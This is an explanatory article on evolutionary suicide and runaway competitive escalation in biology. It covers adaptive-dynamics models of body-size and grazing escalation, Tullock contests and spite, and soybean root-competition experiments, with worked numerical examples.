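# Evolutionary suicide and runaway competitive escalation in evolving populations

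## What is evolutionary suicide?

Evolutionary suicide is the extinction of a population through its own adaptation. Natural selection changes a heritable trait in steps, each of which spreads because it helps the individuals that carry it, until the population reaches a trait value at which it cannot survive. Biologists also call the process Darwinian extinction or self-extinction. They have studied it mostly in mathematical models, in many of which the external environment stays constant.

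Overharvesting is the clearest example. In a hypothetical lake, snails graze a bed of water plants. A snail that grazes slightly harder than its neighbours gets more food and leaves more offspring, which inherit the habit. After enough generations, every snail grazes at the new rate and the bed is thinner. A snail that grazes even harder then has the same kind of advantage, and the process repeats. The plants shelter one another from waves, so once the bed is thin enough, storms tear out what is left and the snails starve.

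A snail never did worse by grazing harder than the snails around it. Restraint would have saved the bed only if nearly all the snails had practised it, and a restrained snail among hard grazers just eats less. Selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than others, whether or not the population survives. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg explains that selection acts on individuals, strictly speaking on genes, so a trait can benefit its owner and still ruin the species. An essay in the online collection Read the Sequences describes the opposite case, a "Frodo gene" whose carrier dies to save the whole species. The gene becomes rarer because its carrier is dead and most of the animals it rescued lack the gene.

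### How a mutant invades

Most work on evolutionary suicide uses adaptive dynamics, a mathematical method that follows evolution as a series of rare mutants. The resident is the type that makes up the population, and the mutant is a rare new type that may spread in it. If all the snails graze at intensity 1.0 and one is born that grazes at 1.1, that one is the mutant and the others are residents. The method assumes that mutations are rare enough for the population to settle before the next one appears.

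Whether the newcomer spreads depends on its invasion fitness, f(x′, x), which is the long-run per-capita growth rate of a rare mutant with trait x′ in the environment that residents with trait x have created. The mutant can spread if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. Suppose, for example, that the snails die at a rate of 0.2 per month and produce young in proportion to what they eat. Residents with trait 1.0 graze the bed down until their birth rate is also 0.2, so their numbers hold steady. A mutant with trait 1.1 takes a tenth more food from the same bed, so its birth rate is 0.22 and f(1.1, 1.0) is 0.02 per month.

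The rule f(x, x) = 0 follows from the set-up. A "mutant" identical to the residents must grow at the residents' own rate, and a settled population has a long-run growth rate of zero. So once the 1.1 snails have taken over, they too merely replace themselves, because they have thinned the bed until their births are back at 0.2. They gained only relative to other snails. The population cannot drift back, because the old type now fares worse than the new one, with f(1.0, 1.1) at about −0.018.

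The slope of invasion fitness at the resident's own trait value is the selection gradient:

g(x) = ∂f(x′, x)/∂x′, taken at x′ = x

The sign of the gradient gives the direction of evolution. For the snails the gradient is 0.2/x, which is positive at every intensity, so selection favours harder grazing wherever the population starts. A mutant that can invade does not always take over, but Vitale and Kisdi (2018) note in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* that it does when mutations are small and the gradient is not close to zero. The mutant then excludes the old resident and becomes the resident that the next mutant competes with.

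A long run of such replacements approximates a smooth path. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, give the equation for it in its simplest form:

dx/dt = ½ μ σ² N(x) g(x)

Here μ is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and N(x) is the equilibrium size of the resident population. Only g(x) can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of evolution. The speed of evolution is proportional to population size because more parents produce more mutants. The equation has no term for whether the population can survive at the next trait value.

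### Why individual gain and population survival come apart

An individual's environment includes its rivals, so it changes as they evolve. Selection is frequency-dependent when the advantage of one type over another depends on which types make up the population. Dieckmann and Ferrière's example is the side-blotched lizard, whose males follow one of three mating strategies. Territorial males win among mate-guarders, mate-guarders win among sneakers, and sneakers win among territorial males, so no strategy is best in general. The snails are a much milder case, since the 1.1 type's lead over the 1.0 type falls only from 0.020 per month while the 1.0 type is common to 0.018 after the 1.1 type has thinned the bed. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) turn this comparison into a formal test. Selection is frequency-independent if the difference in growth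 rate between two types is the same in every environment that the population can bring about.

Frequency dependence explains why a trait can keep spreading while it makes life worse for everyone, but not why the population should die out. In many models, extinction results from an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when the population is sparse. The usual example is animals too scattered to find mates. Vitale and Kisdi explain that predators can also cause an Allee effect, because most predators are busy eating when prey are plentiful but hunting when prey are scarce, so each remaining prey animal runs a higher risk. If the effect is strong enough, a population below a certain size shrinks until it dies out. In the lake, the plants have an Allee effect because thin stands lose their shelter from the waves.

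The snails also show a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource but all lose when everyone does. Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968, writing about people. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, observe that the remedies proposed for people rely on skills such as negotiation, which leaves open how other organisms avoid the tragedy. Parvinen and Dieckmann treat evolutionary suicide as a close relative of Hardin's tragedy. The two differ because a population that overuses a commons may survive indefinitely, smaller and hungrier, without going extinct.

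### The boundary and the mutant that crosses it

The term evolutionary suicide comes from the ecologist Régis Ferrière. He and Dieckmann define it as a sequence of trait substitutions, driven by mutation and selection, that takes an initially viable population across a boundary in the space of possible traits beyond which it cannot persist. A trait substitution is the complete replacement of a resident by a mutant.

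A type that could not survive on its own can still spread, because its growth rate while it is rare depends on the environment the residents maintain. Suppose the plant bed can sustain any grazing intensity up to 2.0 and none above it. The resident snails graze at 1.95, and a mutant appears that grazes at 2.05. The bed is still in the state the residents have left it in, so the mutant eats about 5% more than they do. Its invasion fitness is therefore positive, about 0.010 per month, and it multiplies, even though a population made up entirely of such snails could not persist.

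As the mutants replace the residents, average grazing climbs past 2.0 and the bed thins below the density at which it can renew itself. Births then fall short of deaths in both types. The remaining residents, which graze at 1.95, could have lived on that bed indefinitely without the mutants, but now they starve too. Because of the Allee effect, a bed that is already too sparse keeps shrinking even if most of the snails die and grazing eases. Dieckmann and Ferrière compare the mutant's invasion with the "Trojan gene effect" that Muir and Howard discussed in 1999, though that effect involves no gradual evolution towards the extinction threshold.

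How sudden the extinction is depends on the timescale. The snails may take many generations to starve, but that is abrupt compared with the long evolution from 1.0 to 1.95, and a single substitution separates a living population from an extinct one. Gyllenberg stresses that the population dies out from a fairly high density. This also means it need not run short of mutants as it evolves towards extinction, as a population dwindling towards zero would. Ferrière's wording does not require a sudden drop. In most known models the boundary is a catastrophic bifurcation, a trait value at which the population's stable state vanishes, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator that evolves across a smooth transition and dies out when a competing species moves in.

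### Neighbouring processes

If the plants in the same lake did not need shelter, even a sparse bed would regrow. Selection would still favor harder grazing at every step, and beyond some intensity each step would leave fewer snails than the one before, but no trait value would make extinction inevitable. This is evolutionary deterioration rather than evolutionary suicide. Selection shrinks the population gradually, without a sudden collapse, until a bad winter or a run of failed broods may wipe it out.

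If the exposed part of the bed fails as before but a hardy remnant survives in a rocky cove, the snails might crash from 10,000 to 500 and stay there. Such a drop to a much lower but still positive population size is an evolutionary collapse. Chance events can wipe out a population of 500 more easily than one of 10,000, and Dieckmann and Ferrière accept "stochastic evolutionary suicide" as a loose name for collapse or deterioration that ends this way. The name blurs a distinction, because in evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, extinction follows from the trait value alone, without any chance event.

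Most accounts of extinction start with a change that the species did not cause. For example, a lake warms, its plants die back, and its snails decline because they cannot yet live on what replaces the plants. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, describe adaptation under these conditions as a race in which helpful gene variants must become common before the population dies out. If they do, biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Genetic variation makes rescue more likely, but it can harm a population heading towards evolutionary suicide by supplying the variants that bring it closer to extinction. Ferriere and Legendre (2013), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory*, conclude that low genetic variation may reduce the risk of evolutionary suicide.

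Mutational meltdown starts in a small population. Suppose that a drought leaves a few dozen snails in one pool. Among so few, chance can outweigh selection, so slightly harmful mutations can spread to every snail. LaBar and Adami describe a feedback in which the accumulated mutations shrink the population, which weakens selection further and lets more harmful mutations spread. Meltdown therefore happens because selection is too weak to remove mutations that harm the individual, whereas in evolutionary suicide selection is effective and the population may be large until shortly before extinction.

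An evolutionary trap is a mismatch between an old habit and a new environment. Suppose the snails lay their eggs on smooth dark surfaces, which used to be leaves, but the lake now also contains plastic sheeting, where the eggs die. The habit may well destroy the population, but snails that avoid plastic leave more young, so selection would remove the habit given enough time. Harder grazing is different because selection keeps favoring it until the population collapses. Ferriere and Legendre use the similar term "evolutionary trapping" for a process that does end in evolutionary suicide. In their sense, the external environment changes and the population's trait keeps tracking an evolutionarily stable state that is viable for the time being, until this path leads to evolutionary suicide.

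### How the idea developed

Darwin thought evolutionary suicide could not happen, writing in 1859 that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". The snails are consistent with a narrow reading of this claim, because each mutation benefited the snail in which it arose and did harm only later, when the others carried it too. But a population is not necessarily safe just because each mutation benefits the individual in which it arises. Darwin himself knew of an exception, since he saw that competition for mates could favour traits that lower survival. Dieckmann and Ferrière suspect that this was one reason he kept sexual selection separate from natural selection.

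Much later theory still pictured evolution as improvement. In 1932 Sewall Wright described it as climbing a hill on a fixed fitness landscape, although he recognised that this picture fails under frequency dependence. In R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem, average fitness always rises. Because no population can grow faster and faster for ever, Fisher had to assume that a steady "deterioration" of the environment offset this rise. He attributed the deterioration to harmful mutations and to changes in geology, climate and other organisms. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain it more simply as a result of change in the evolving population itself. In the same way, the thinner bed offset the snails' extra 0.02 per month.

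By 1932, J. B. S. Haldane had argued that selection in a rare and scattered species makes organisms better at dealing with their surroundings, but "as soon as a species becomes fairly dense matters are entirely different", because its members start competing with one another. Trees are the standard example. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection raises the average height, even though growing wood takes energy that would have gone into seeds. Dieckmann and Ferrière credit Haldane with first explaining that this process may end in extinction. López-Sepulcre and Rankin, in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, also trace to him the idea that adaptation in individuals need not give the best result for the population.

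Haldane made his argument in words, and a mathematical counterpart came about sixty years later, when Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published two models in 1994. In one, larger animals win contests against smaller ones, and body size can increase without limit while the population dwindles. The paper's title calls this "self-extinction", but the population in the model never reaches zero, so in later terminology it is deterioration. In the other, prey forage less and less to avoid predators, until their numbers fall below a threshold and crash. Vitale and Kisdi regard this second model as the earliest example of evolutionary suicide proper.

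Ferrière introduced the term "evolutionary suicide" in 2000. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) identified the conditions that must hold at the boundary for it to occur. They also showed that it can occur in a single unstructured population, not only in the networks of local populations linked by migration where theorists had already found it. Colleen Webb introduced the term "Darwinian extinction" in a 2003 paper intended to classify such extinctions across ecological interactions.

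One piece of the older view held out longer. Under optimizing selection evolution always increases some fixed function of the trait, and it is natural to suppose that a population which keeps improving in this sense must be safe. Dieckmann and Ferrière had a simple reason for doubt. In their example the population next year is

N(t+1) = r(x) exp(−αN(t)) N(t)

where N(t) is this year's population, r(x) is the growth factor that the trait provides when there is no crowding, and α measures the effect of crowding. A mutant invades whenever its r is higher than the resident's, so evolution maximizes r. Average population size, which is (1/α) ln r(x), goes up as well. But a high r makes the population overshoot and crash in wider and wider swings, with low points ever closer to zero, and the risk of extinction rises along with the average. Parvinen and Dieckmann carried the argument to its end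 in 2013. They built a model in which optimizing selection drives a population extinct with no help from chance, after a period of strong fluctuations, and a second in which selection is not even frequency-dependent. Frequency dependence is therefore a common cause of evolutionary suicide and no part of its definition.

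## Why does selection favour costly competitive traits that leave everyone worse off?

A tree can use only the light its neighbours have not caught. Suppose two trees of equal height stand side by side and share light that supplies 100 units of energy a year, so each gets 50. Each tree puts 2 units a year into wood for every metre of height and the rest into seeds. At 10 metres, 20 units go into wood and 30 into seeds.

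A mutation now makes one of the trees grow to 11 metres, and the extra height lets it take 5 units of light from its neighbour. It captures 55 units, uses 22 to make wood and has 33 left for seeds, while the shaded neighbour has 25. The taller type therefore spreads until every tree is 11 metres tall. Each tree then gets 50 units of light again, but 22 still go into wood, which leaves only 28 for seeds. Every tree is worse off than at 10 metres, but none can gain by returning to that height alone, because a 10-metre tree among 11-metre trees has only 25 units for seeds.

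A tree's share of the light depends on how much taller it is than its neighbours, but the resources it puts into wood depend on its whole height. Extra height therefore brings more light only until the neighbours catch up, while the extra wood still takes resources. When every tree is 20 metres tall, each has 10 units left for seeds, but a tree of 21 metres among them would have 13, so selection still favours growing taller. Dieckmann and Ferrière add that taller trees may also take longer to mature. Dieckmann and Metz (2006), in *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, conclude that such increases in height can lower both the carrying capacity (the number of individuals the environment can support) and the growth rate of an uncrowded population.

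### A model of asymmetric competition

Unlike the example of two trees, the 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams can show what happens to the size of a population, because the number of animals in the model depends on how large they have evolved to be. Competition is asymmetric, meaning that the larger of two rivals harms the smaller more than the smaller harms it. The environment also supports fewer large animals than small ones.

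The model belongs to the Lotka–Volterra family, the standard equations for competing populations. If N residents of size x are present, a rare mutant of size x′ has the invasion fitness

f(x′, x) = r [1 − α(x′, x) N / K(x′)]

Here r is the growth rate without crowding, and K(x′) is the carrying capacity for animals of the mutant's size. The factor α(x′, x) is the harm one resident does to the mutant, relative to the harm one animal does to another of equal size. The mutant increases in number if the crowding it experiences, αN, is below its own carrying capacity.

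Matsuda and Abrams let both α and K change exponentially, with fairly general functions in the exponents. The simplest choice is a straight line for each:

α(x′, x) = exp(−a(x′ − x)) and K(x) = K₀ exp(−kx)

Each unit of extra size cuts the harm suffered from rivals at rate a and cuts carrying capacity at rate k. Residents are all equal, so for them α is 1 and their number settles at N = K(x). Putting this into the invasion fitness gives

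f(x′, x) = r [1 − exp(−(a − k)(x′ − x))]

For a larger mutant, x′ − x is positive, so f is positive exactly when a exceeds k. The selection gradient, g(x) = r(a − k), does not depend on x, so selection for greater size is as strong in large individuals as it was in their small ancestors.

With a = 0.10 and k = 0.06, a population starts with 10,000 animals of size 0. By the time it has evolved to size 20, its carrying capacity has fallen to exp(−1.2) of the original value, or about 30%, and 3,012 animals remain. A mutant of size 21 then appears. Its carrying capacity is slightly lower, at 2,837, but because it is larger than the residents, the 3,012 of them compete with it only as strongly as 2,725 animals of its own size would. The mutant can therefore increase, at a rate of about 0.039r. Once all the animals are size 21, none has a size advantage, and the population settles at 2,837.

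The population cannot evolve back to its original body size either. A small animal of the original type suffers exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much from each size-20 rival as from one of its own kind. So 3,012 large rivals affect it as much as 22,255 small ones would, more than twice its carrying capacity. Each animal faces more competition even though the population is smaller. Dieckmann and Metz discuss a general form of this result, a "pessimization principle" under which evolution minimizes a measure of environmental quality wherever it maximizes some function of the trait. The model is such a case because, with these straight-line exponents, evolution maximizes size.

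The decline slows because a smaller population produces fewer mutants. At 30% of the original numbers, evolution runs at 30% of its original speed. If mutations keep the same frequency and size, the second 20 units of growth take 3.3 times as long as the first. But size keeps increasing, and by size 154 the formula gives fewer than one animal. Only an equation without chance events can give a fraction of an animal. Dieckmann and Ferrière report that Mathias and Kisdi demonstrated actual extinction in a model that follows individuals.

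Selection favours larger animals here only because competition is asymmetric. If a were zero, the gradient would be −rk, so selection would favour smaller animals and the population would grow.

### How rising costs stop the growth

Geritz and Kisdi (2007), in *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament*, describe body size as evolving under two opposing forces. An animal benefits from being larger than its opponents, but large size also has disadvantages that don't depend on who those opponents are. Body size stops evolving upward when the harm from a further increase equals the benefit.

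In the Matsuda and Abrams model this needs a cost that rises faster than a straight line. Replace kx in the exponent of K with 0.002x². The next unit of size then cuts capacity at a rate of 0.004x, which is nothing at first, 0.06 at size 15 and 0.10 at size 25. The gradient becomes

g(x) = r(0.10 − 0.004x)

Selection favours larger animals below size 25 and smaller ones above it, so body size settles at 25. Selection stops increasing size at that point because a further increase no longer benefits the individual. By then, carrying capacity has fallen to exp(−1.25) of its original value, about 29%, even though the population would be largest at size 0.

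A rising cost does not necessarily stop escalation. At some size, growing one unit larger must add more cost than advantage. If the added cost per unit rises towards 0.09 but the added advantage is 0.10, escalation never stops. It would not stop just because very large leads bring little extra benefit, either. Mutations are small, so a mutant competes only with residents slightly smaller than itself, and its success depends on the value of a slight lead.

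Selection for larger size can also stop because there are fewer rivals left to beat. In a 2002 model by Dercole and colleagues, which Dieckmann and Ferrière review, larger animals reproduce less. In a simplified example without the model's Allee effect, net growth without crowding starts at 1.0 a year and falls by 0.02 with each unit of size. Each equal-sized rival adds 0.001 to an animal's yearly death rate, and being one unit larger than its rivals cuts that harm by a tenth. At size 0 there are 1,000 animals, so an extra unit of size lowers an animal's yearly death rate by 0.1 and its reproductive rate by 0.02. At size 40 there are only 200 animals, so an extra unit lowers both rates by 0.02 and selection no longer favours larger size.

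The linear version of the Matsuda and Abrams model lacks this check on escalation. Larger animals in it are more sensitive to crowding, so the carrying capacity falls along with the population, and the pressure on each animal stays the same. Whether escalation stops by itself therefore depends on which part of the life cycle it harms. Dieckmann and Metz state more generally that strongly asymmetric competition reduces population density whenever greater competitive ability reduces longevity or fecundity enough. How far density falls, and whether it reaches a threshold, depends on the model.

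### Contests for a fixed prize

Economists have a simpler model of the same waste. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to analyse rent-seeking, in which people spend resources on capturing a gain and not on creating one, as when firms lobby for a single licence. There are n players and one prize worth V. Player i spends an effort xᵢ, which is lost whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, X. Its expected payoff is

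πᵢ = V xᵢ / X − xᵢ

Consider first players who each maximize their own payoff. One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the expected prize by V(X − xᵢ)/X². If all players are alike, each spends x and X is nx, so the gain equals the cost when V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. The solution is

x = V(n − 1)/n²

At the Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own payoff by changing its effort alone. With a prize of 100 and two rivals, each spends 25. Total spending is 50, so dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the rivals spend competing for it, is 50%. Each player has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent 1. Its expected payoff is 25. With ten players, each spends 9 and dissipation is 90%.

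Evolution may give a different answer. In a population of constant size, a type can spread even if it leaves fewer offspring than it would have left by behaving differently, as long as its rivals leave fewer still. So let all n members of a population compete in the same contest, and let one mutant spend y while the others spend x. The mutant's payoff minus that of any one rival is

(y − x) [V / (y + (n − 1)x) − 1]

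Suppose each resident's effort is x = V/n, so that their total effort equals the prize. If the mutant's effort is higher, the first factor is positive, but total effort exceeds V and the bracket is negative. If its effort is lower, both signs flip. Either way, the mutant does worse than the residents. An effort of V/n is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that when everyone uses it, no rare mutant can do better than the residents. If the residents all used any other effort, a mutant slightly closer to V/n would do better than they do.

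With a prize of 100 and two rivals, each now spends 50, so their total spending equals the prize and on average neither makes a net gain. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that evolutionarily stable behaviour exists in these contests and differs from the Nash equilibrium. The reason, given in their subtitle, is spite. A player can gain an advantage by harming itself if it harms its rivals more.

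### Why small populations reward harming rivals

If two players each spend 25, each expects a payoff of 25. When one raises its effort to 30, its chance of winning rises to 30/55, but its payoff falls to 24.5. The other player's payoff falls further, to 20.5, so the player that raised its effort is now ahead by 4. If reproduction depends on doing better than the other player, the higher-effort type spreads.

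The same comparison prevents any retreat from 50. A player that cuts its effort from 50 to 25 raises its own payoff from 0 to 8.3, but it raises its rival's from 0 to 16.7.

This works only because the rival is a large part of the population. To see how the effect depends on numbers, let pairs form at random from a population of N individuals and play for a prize of V. A mutant that spends slightly more harms whichever resident it meets, but any given resident is that opponent with a chance of only 1/(N − 1), so the average resident bears only that fraction of the harm. Adding this fraction to the mutant's own gain changes the stable effort from V/4 to

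x = (V/4) × N/(N − 1)

| Population size, N | Stable effort per player when V = 100 | Total spending per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 50.5 |

In a population of 100, harming one rival hardly changes the average that the mutant has to beat, and the stable effort is almost back at the Nash value. Spite therefore adds to the waste but is not its main source. In a large population, selection favours only increases in effort that benefit the individual, and these alone use up half the value of the prize in every two-player contest. Spite is not needed to explain the costly traits of the trees and the animals of the Matsuda and Abrams model.

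One formula gives both results for a contest between two players. If each player subtracts s times the other's payoff from their own, the equilibrium effort is (1 + s)V/4. With a prize of V = 100, that is 25 for players who ignore each other's payoff (s = 0) and 50 for players who care only about the difference (s = 1). *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) proves that mutual spite can only harm the contestants' material payoffs and mutual altruism can only help them. In other kinds of interaction, each can either raise or lower material payoffs.

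Total spending can even exceed the value of the prize. If returns to effort are increasing, so that the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to the power 1.5, the stable effort of two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 rises from 50 to 75. Together they spend 150, and each loses 25 on average. A player who stayed out would lose nothing, but its rival would win the prize by spending 75 and gain 25, so selection would favour the rival. In *Is it really overdissipation?*, Leininger contrasts this with the Nash equilibrium, where a finite number of players who do not randomize always spend less in total than the prize is worth.

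Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that people would behave in this way. For the evolutionary process to work among people, they would have to imitate whoever does best, which Sano considers implausible because it can leave players worse off than if they had stayed out. The objection has force for firms and lobbyists, who can notice that they are losing money, but much less for plants and animals, whose inherited levels of effort spread or disappear according to the number of offspring, whether or not the contest was worth entering. But organisms need reserves to survive contests that use more resources than they return, and a population cannot maintain itself on such contests alone.

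*The Dark Side of the Force* examines contests that players can choose to enter at a cost. It finds that players enter more often, and profit less, under evolutionary stability than in the Nash equilibrium. Expected spending can then exceed the prize even when returns to effort diminish.

### Root competition in soybeans

Roots compete for water and nutrients much as leaves compete for light. The University of Texas paper *Competitive games among plants* classes both tall trunks and fine roots as "competitive overinvestments", which an individual needs to compete but which can lower the group's productivity.

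Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, built a model of the root contest and tested it on soybeans. If plant i grows uᵢ units of root and all the plants in the same soil grow x units together, its net gain is

Gᵢ = (uᵢ/x) H(x) − C(uᵢ)

H(x) is the total resources that the roots take up, which levels off as roots fill the soil, and C is the cost of growing them. The first term has the same form as in Tullock's contest, except that the prize grows somewhat with total effort. A new root takes up some resources that no plant would otherwise have reached and some that a neighbour would have taken. The plant gains from both, but only the first adds to the plants' total uptake.

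*Root tragedy of the commons* (2022) reconstructs the model's results for ten plants in a fixed amount of soil. The net gain per plant is 0.340 when each plant has its own compartment and 0.203 when all ten share the whole soil. A single neighbour causes most of this loss, since the gain is already down to 0.233 when the plants share compartments in pairs.

In the glasshouse experiment, some soybeans were "owners", each with its own soil. The others grew in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients, so the amount per plant was the same. Sharing plants grew 85% more root mass than owners, but owners produced 30% more seed by weight. Owners had more pods (8.70 against 7.66), more seeds in each pod (1.87 against 1.72) and heavier seeds (0.205 g against 0.195 g). Multiplying these figures gives about 3.3 g of seed per owner and 2.6 g per sharing plant. Total plant mass did not differ, so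 the sharing plants had put more of their growth into roots and less into seeds.

The experiment compared plants within one lifetime, so it tests whether competitors overinvest at the expense of seeds, as the theory requires, but cannot show that selection produced this behaviour. *Root tragedy of the commons* distinguishes an inherited tendency to grow many roots, which a plant would show even when alone, from a flexible response to the state of the soil. Only the flexible response would appear as a difference between owners and sharers.

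Three studies published between 2002 and 2005 repeated the design with similar results. Critics then pointed out that each sharing plant could send roots through twice as much soil as an owner could, so the extra root growth may have been a response to the larger soil volume rather than to a rival. Other critics noted that a neighbour also depletes the nutrients, and that weighing two tangled root systems together can mislead if one plant is much larger than the other.

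Semchenko, Hutchings and John tested the volume objection on oats in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (2007). They grew two plants to a pot, with a plastic partition, a mesh partition or no partition between them. Half of the pots contained activated carbon, which absorbs the chemicals that roots release. Plants did equally well with and without root competition, so there was no tragedy of the commons. Partitions were associated with weaker root growth, which was caused by the plants' own root chemicals. With carbon in the soil, plants in partitioned pots did better than plants with a competitor. They propose that roots inhibit their own growth in small pots, and that plants in large shared pots place their roots inefficiently.

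*Root tragedy of the commons* defends the original design. It argues that an owner provides an estimate of the root density that yields the most per unit of soil, however many plants share that soil, rather than representing a plant without neighbours. Giving two plants twice the volume keeps the soil per plant constant, and sharing means that each plant can reach its neighbour's half. The paper also argues that experimenters should not add nutrients to replace what the neighbour takes, because that depletion triggers the extra roots.

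The defence works only if an owner grows close to the best root density for its pot. If soybean roots inhibit themselves in small pots, as the oats' roots did, an owner's root mass partly reflects the size of its pot. Sharing plants still had the same resources per plant and turned less of them into seed, so the waste in this experiment is hard to dispute. But it is unclear how much of that waste was caused by the rival and how much by the larger soil volume. Some later soybean tests also did not find a loss of seed.

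A 2021 mesh experiment by Chen and colleagues narrows the possible causes. Mesh separates the two root systems but lets dissolved chemicals through, and there is no net flow of nutrients between two identical plants. Soybeans did not respond to a neighbour behind the mesh. *Root tragedy of the commons* infers that soybeans do not react to the neighbour itself and that the extra roots in the 2001 experiment were a response to depleted soil. But the mesh also kept the volume of soil available to each plant constant, so a soybean that responds only to pot size would have given the same result. Growing plants alone and removing resources from the soil at different rates, as the article proposes, would separate the two explanations better, because it imitates a neighbour's uptake without changing the soil volume.

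Root competition also depends on the distance between plants. Cosmos' *The underground life of plants* describes a later model in which a plant that senses depleted soil on one side grows shorter roots on that side and more roots directly below its stem. Neighbouring root systems then largely separate, but a tragedy of the commons may still result if the plants are very close together. The 85% excess of roots came from two soybeans close together in one container, so it is a poor guide to what widely spaced plants would do.

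## When does escalation end in extinction and not just in a smaller population?

The soybeans that shared their soil set less seed than the others, but still set some. This kind of waste causes extinction only if selection still favours more of it at the trait value where the population can no longer replace itself. The Matsuda and Abrams model has no such value, because its population stays above zero at every finite body size. Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model has one because it combines asymmetric competition with an Allee effect.

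### Asymmetric competition with an Allee effect

The evolving trait x is again adult body size. N is a density and not a head count, so it can be less than 1. In the form that Dieckmann and Ferrière give, a rare mutant of size x′ among residents of size x has the invasion fitness

f(x′, x) = b(x′) N/(1 + N) − d − α(x − x′) N

The first term is the mutant's birth rate. In a very dense population, an animal of size x′ would produce young at the rate b(x′), which is highest at some intermediate size. The factor N/(1 + N) is the Allee effect. Animals achieve 90% of their potential births at a density of 9, 50% at a density of 1, and 9% at a density of 0.1.

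The second term, d, is a death rate that doesn't depend on size or crowding. The third term is the extra mortality from competition. Each unit of resident density adds α(x − x′) to the mutant's death rate, and this amount increases with the residents' size advantage.

The slope of α at equal sizes, β = α′(0), measures how strongly asymmetric the competition is. It is positive, and a mutant that is larger by 0.1 escapes about 0.1β of the harm from each unit of density. (Dieckmann and Ferrière print β = −α′(0), but their own selection gradient is right only without the minus sign.) The gradient is

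g(x) = b′(x) N/(1 + N) + βN

Up to the size of greatest fecundity, growing larger brings more births and fewer deaths, so selection favours it. Beyond that size, b′(x) is negative, so the first term represents the births lost by growing larger and the second represents the deaths avoided.

The benefit and the disadvantage of larger size both shrink as the population thins, but the benefit shrinks faster. If density falls from 3 to 1, the benefit drops to a third of its earlier value, while the disadvantage drops only to two thirds, from 0.75 to 0.5 times the loss of potential births. Falling density therefore weakens selection for size, and the outcome depends on whether that selection reaches zero before the population stops being viable.

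### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the 2001 paper. Let d = 1, α(0) = 1 and b(x) = 6 − x for x from 0 upwards, so that size 0 is the most fecund. In a settled population births equal deaths, which means that (6 − x)N/(1 + N) = 1 + N. Multiplying out gives N² − (4 − x)N + 1 = 0, with the solutions

N = ½ [(4 − x) ± √((4 − x)² − 4)]

The larger solution is the stable density. The smaller is a threshold, below which the animals are too sparse to replace themselves and the population dies out. The solutions exist only if 4 − x is at least 2, so a population of animals larger than size 2 cannot persist.

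Since b′(x) = −1, the gradient is

g(x) = N [β − 1/(1 + N)]

Selection favours larger animals whenever β is greater than 1/(1 + N).

| Size x | Stable density | Threshold density | β needed for selection to favour larger animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If β is below 0.21, a population with body size 0 stays at that size. If β is 0.3, body size increases until 1/(1 + N) reaches 0.3, at a density of 2.33 and a body size of 1.24. The population has lost over a third of its density, but it persists. If β is above 0.5, selection still favours larger animals at body size 2, where the density is 1. No stable density exists at larger sizes, so the population goes extinct.

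As competition becomes more asymmetric, the final density therefore declines smoothly from 3.73 at β = 0.21 to 1 at β = 0.5, then drops to zero just above 0.5. The smooth decline alone would give little reason to expect this drop.

A population in which escalation has halted is more vulnerable to a disaster when β is higher. At size 0, a disaster would have to kill 93% of the animals to push the population below the threshold. With β = 0.3, it would have to kill 82% of the halted population. With β = 0.45, the population halts at a density of 1.22 and the threshold is 0.82, so losing a third of the animals is enough.

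Evolution also does not always end when the gradient is zero. Kisdi's *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition* (1999) shows that a population of one type can split into several distinct types when the larger contestant is more likely to win. In the worked example, the split depends on how α curves. If it bends downwards at equal sizes, mutants slightly larger and slightly smaller than the halted population can both invade.

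### The catastrophic bifurcation at size 2

Vitale and Kisdi point out that a trait acts as a bifurcation parameter for the population, meaning that slow change in the trait can create or remove the population's stable states. At size 2, the stable density and the threshold density meet, and beyond that size neither exists. This is a catastrophic bifurcation called a fold, or saddle-node. In Gyllenberg's diagram of such a case, the stable densities form a curve that ends in a tip. Evolution moves the population along the curve, and at the tip the only stable state left is zero density.

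With β = 0.6, a mutant can carry the population past the tip. Residents of size 1.95 have a density of 1.25, and their birth and death rates are both 2.25. A mutant of size 2.05 has a birth rate of 2.194, which is 0.056 lower. If α is nearly linear over so small a difference in size, the mutant's death rate is 2.175, which is 0.075 lower. The mutant therefore increases at a rate of about 0.019. But once every animal is of size 2.05, the death rate exceeds the birth rate by at least 0.025 at every density.

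During the crash, selection turns against large size too late to prevent extinction. Smaller animals gain the advantage once the density falls below 0.67, because β then no longer exceeds 1/(1 + N). By that point the population can't recover, since animals of size 1.95 can do so only from a density above 0.80.

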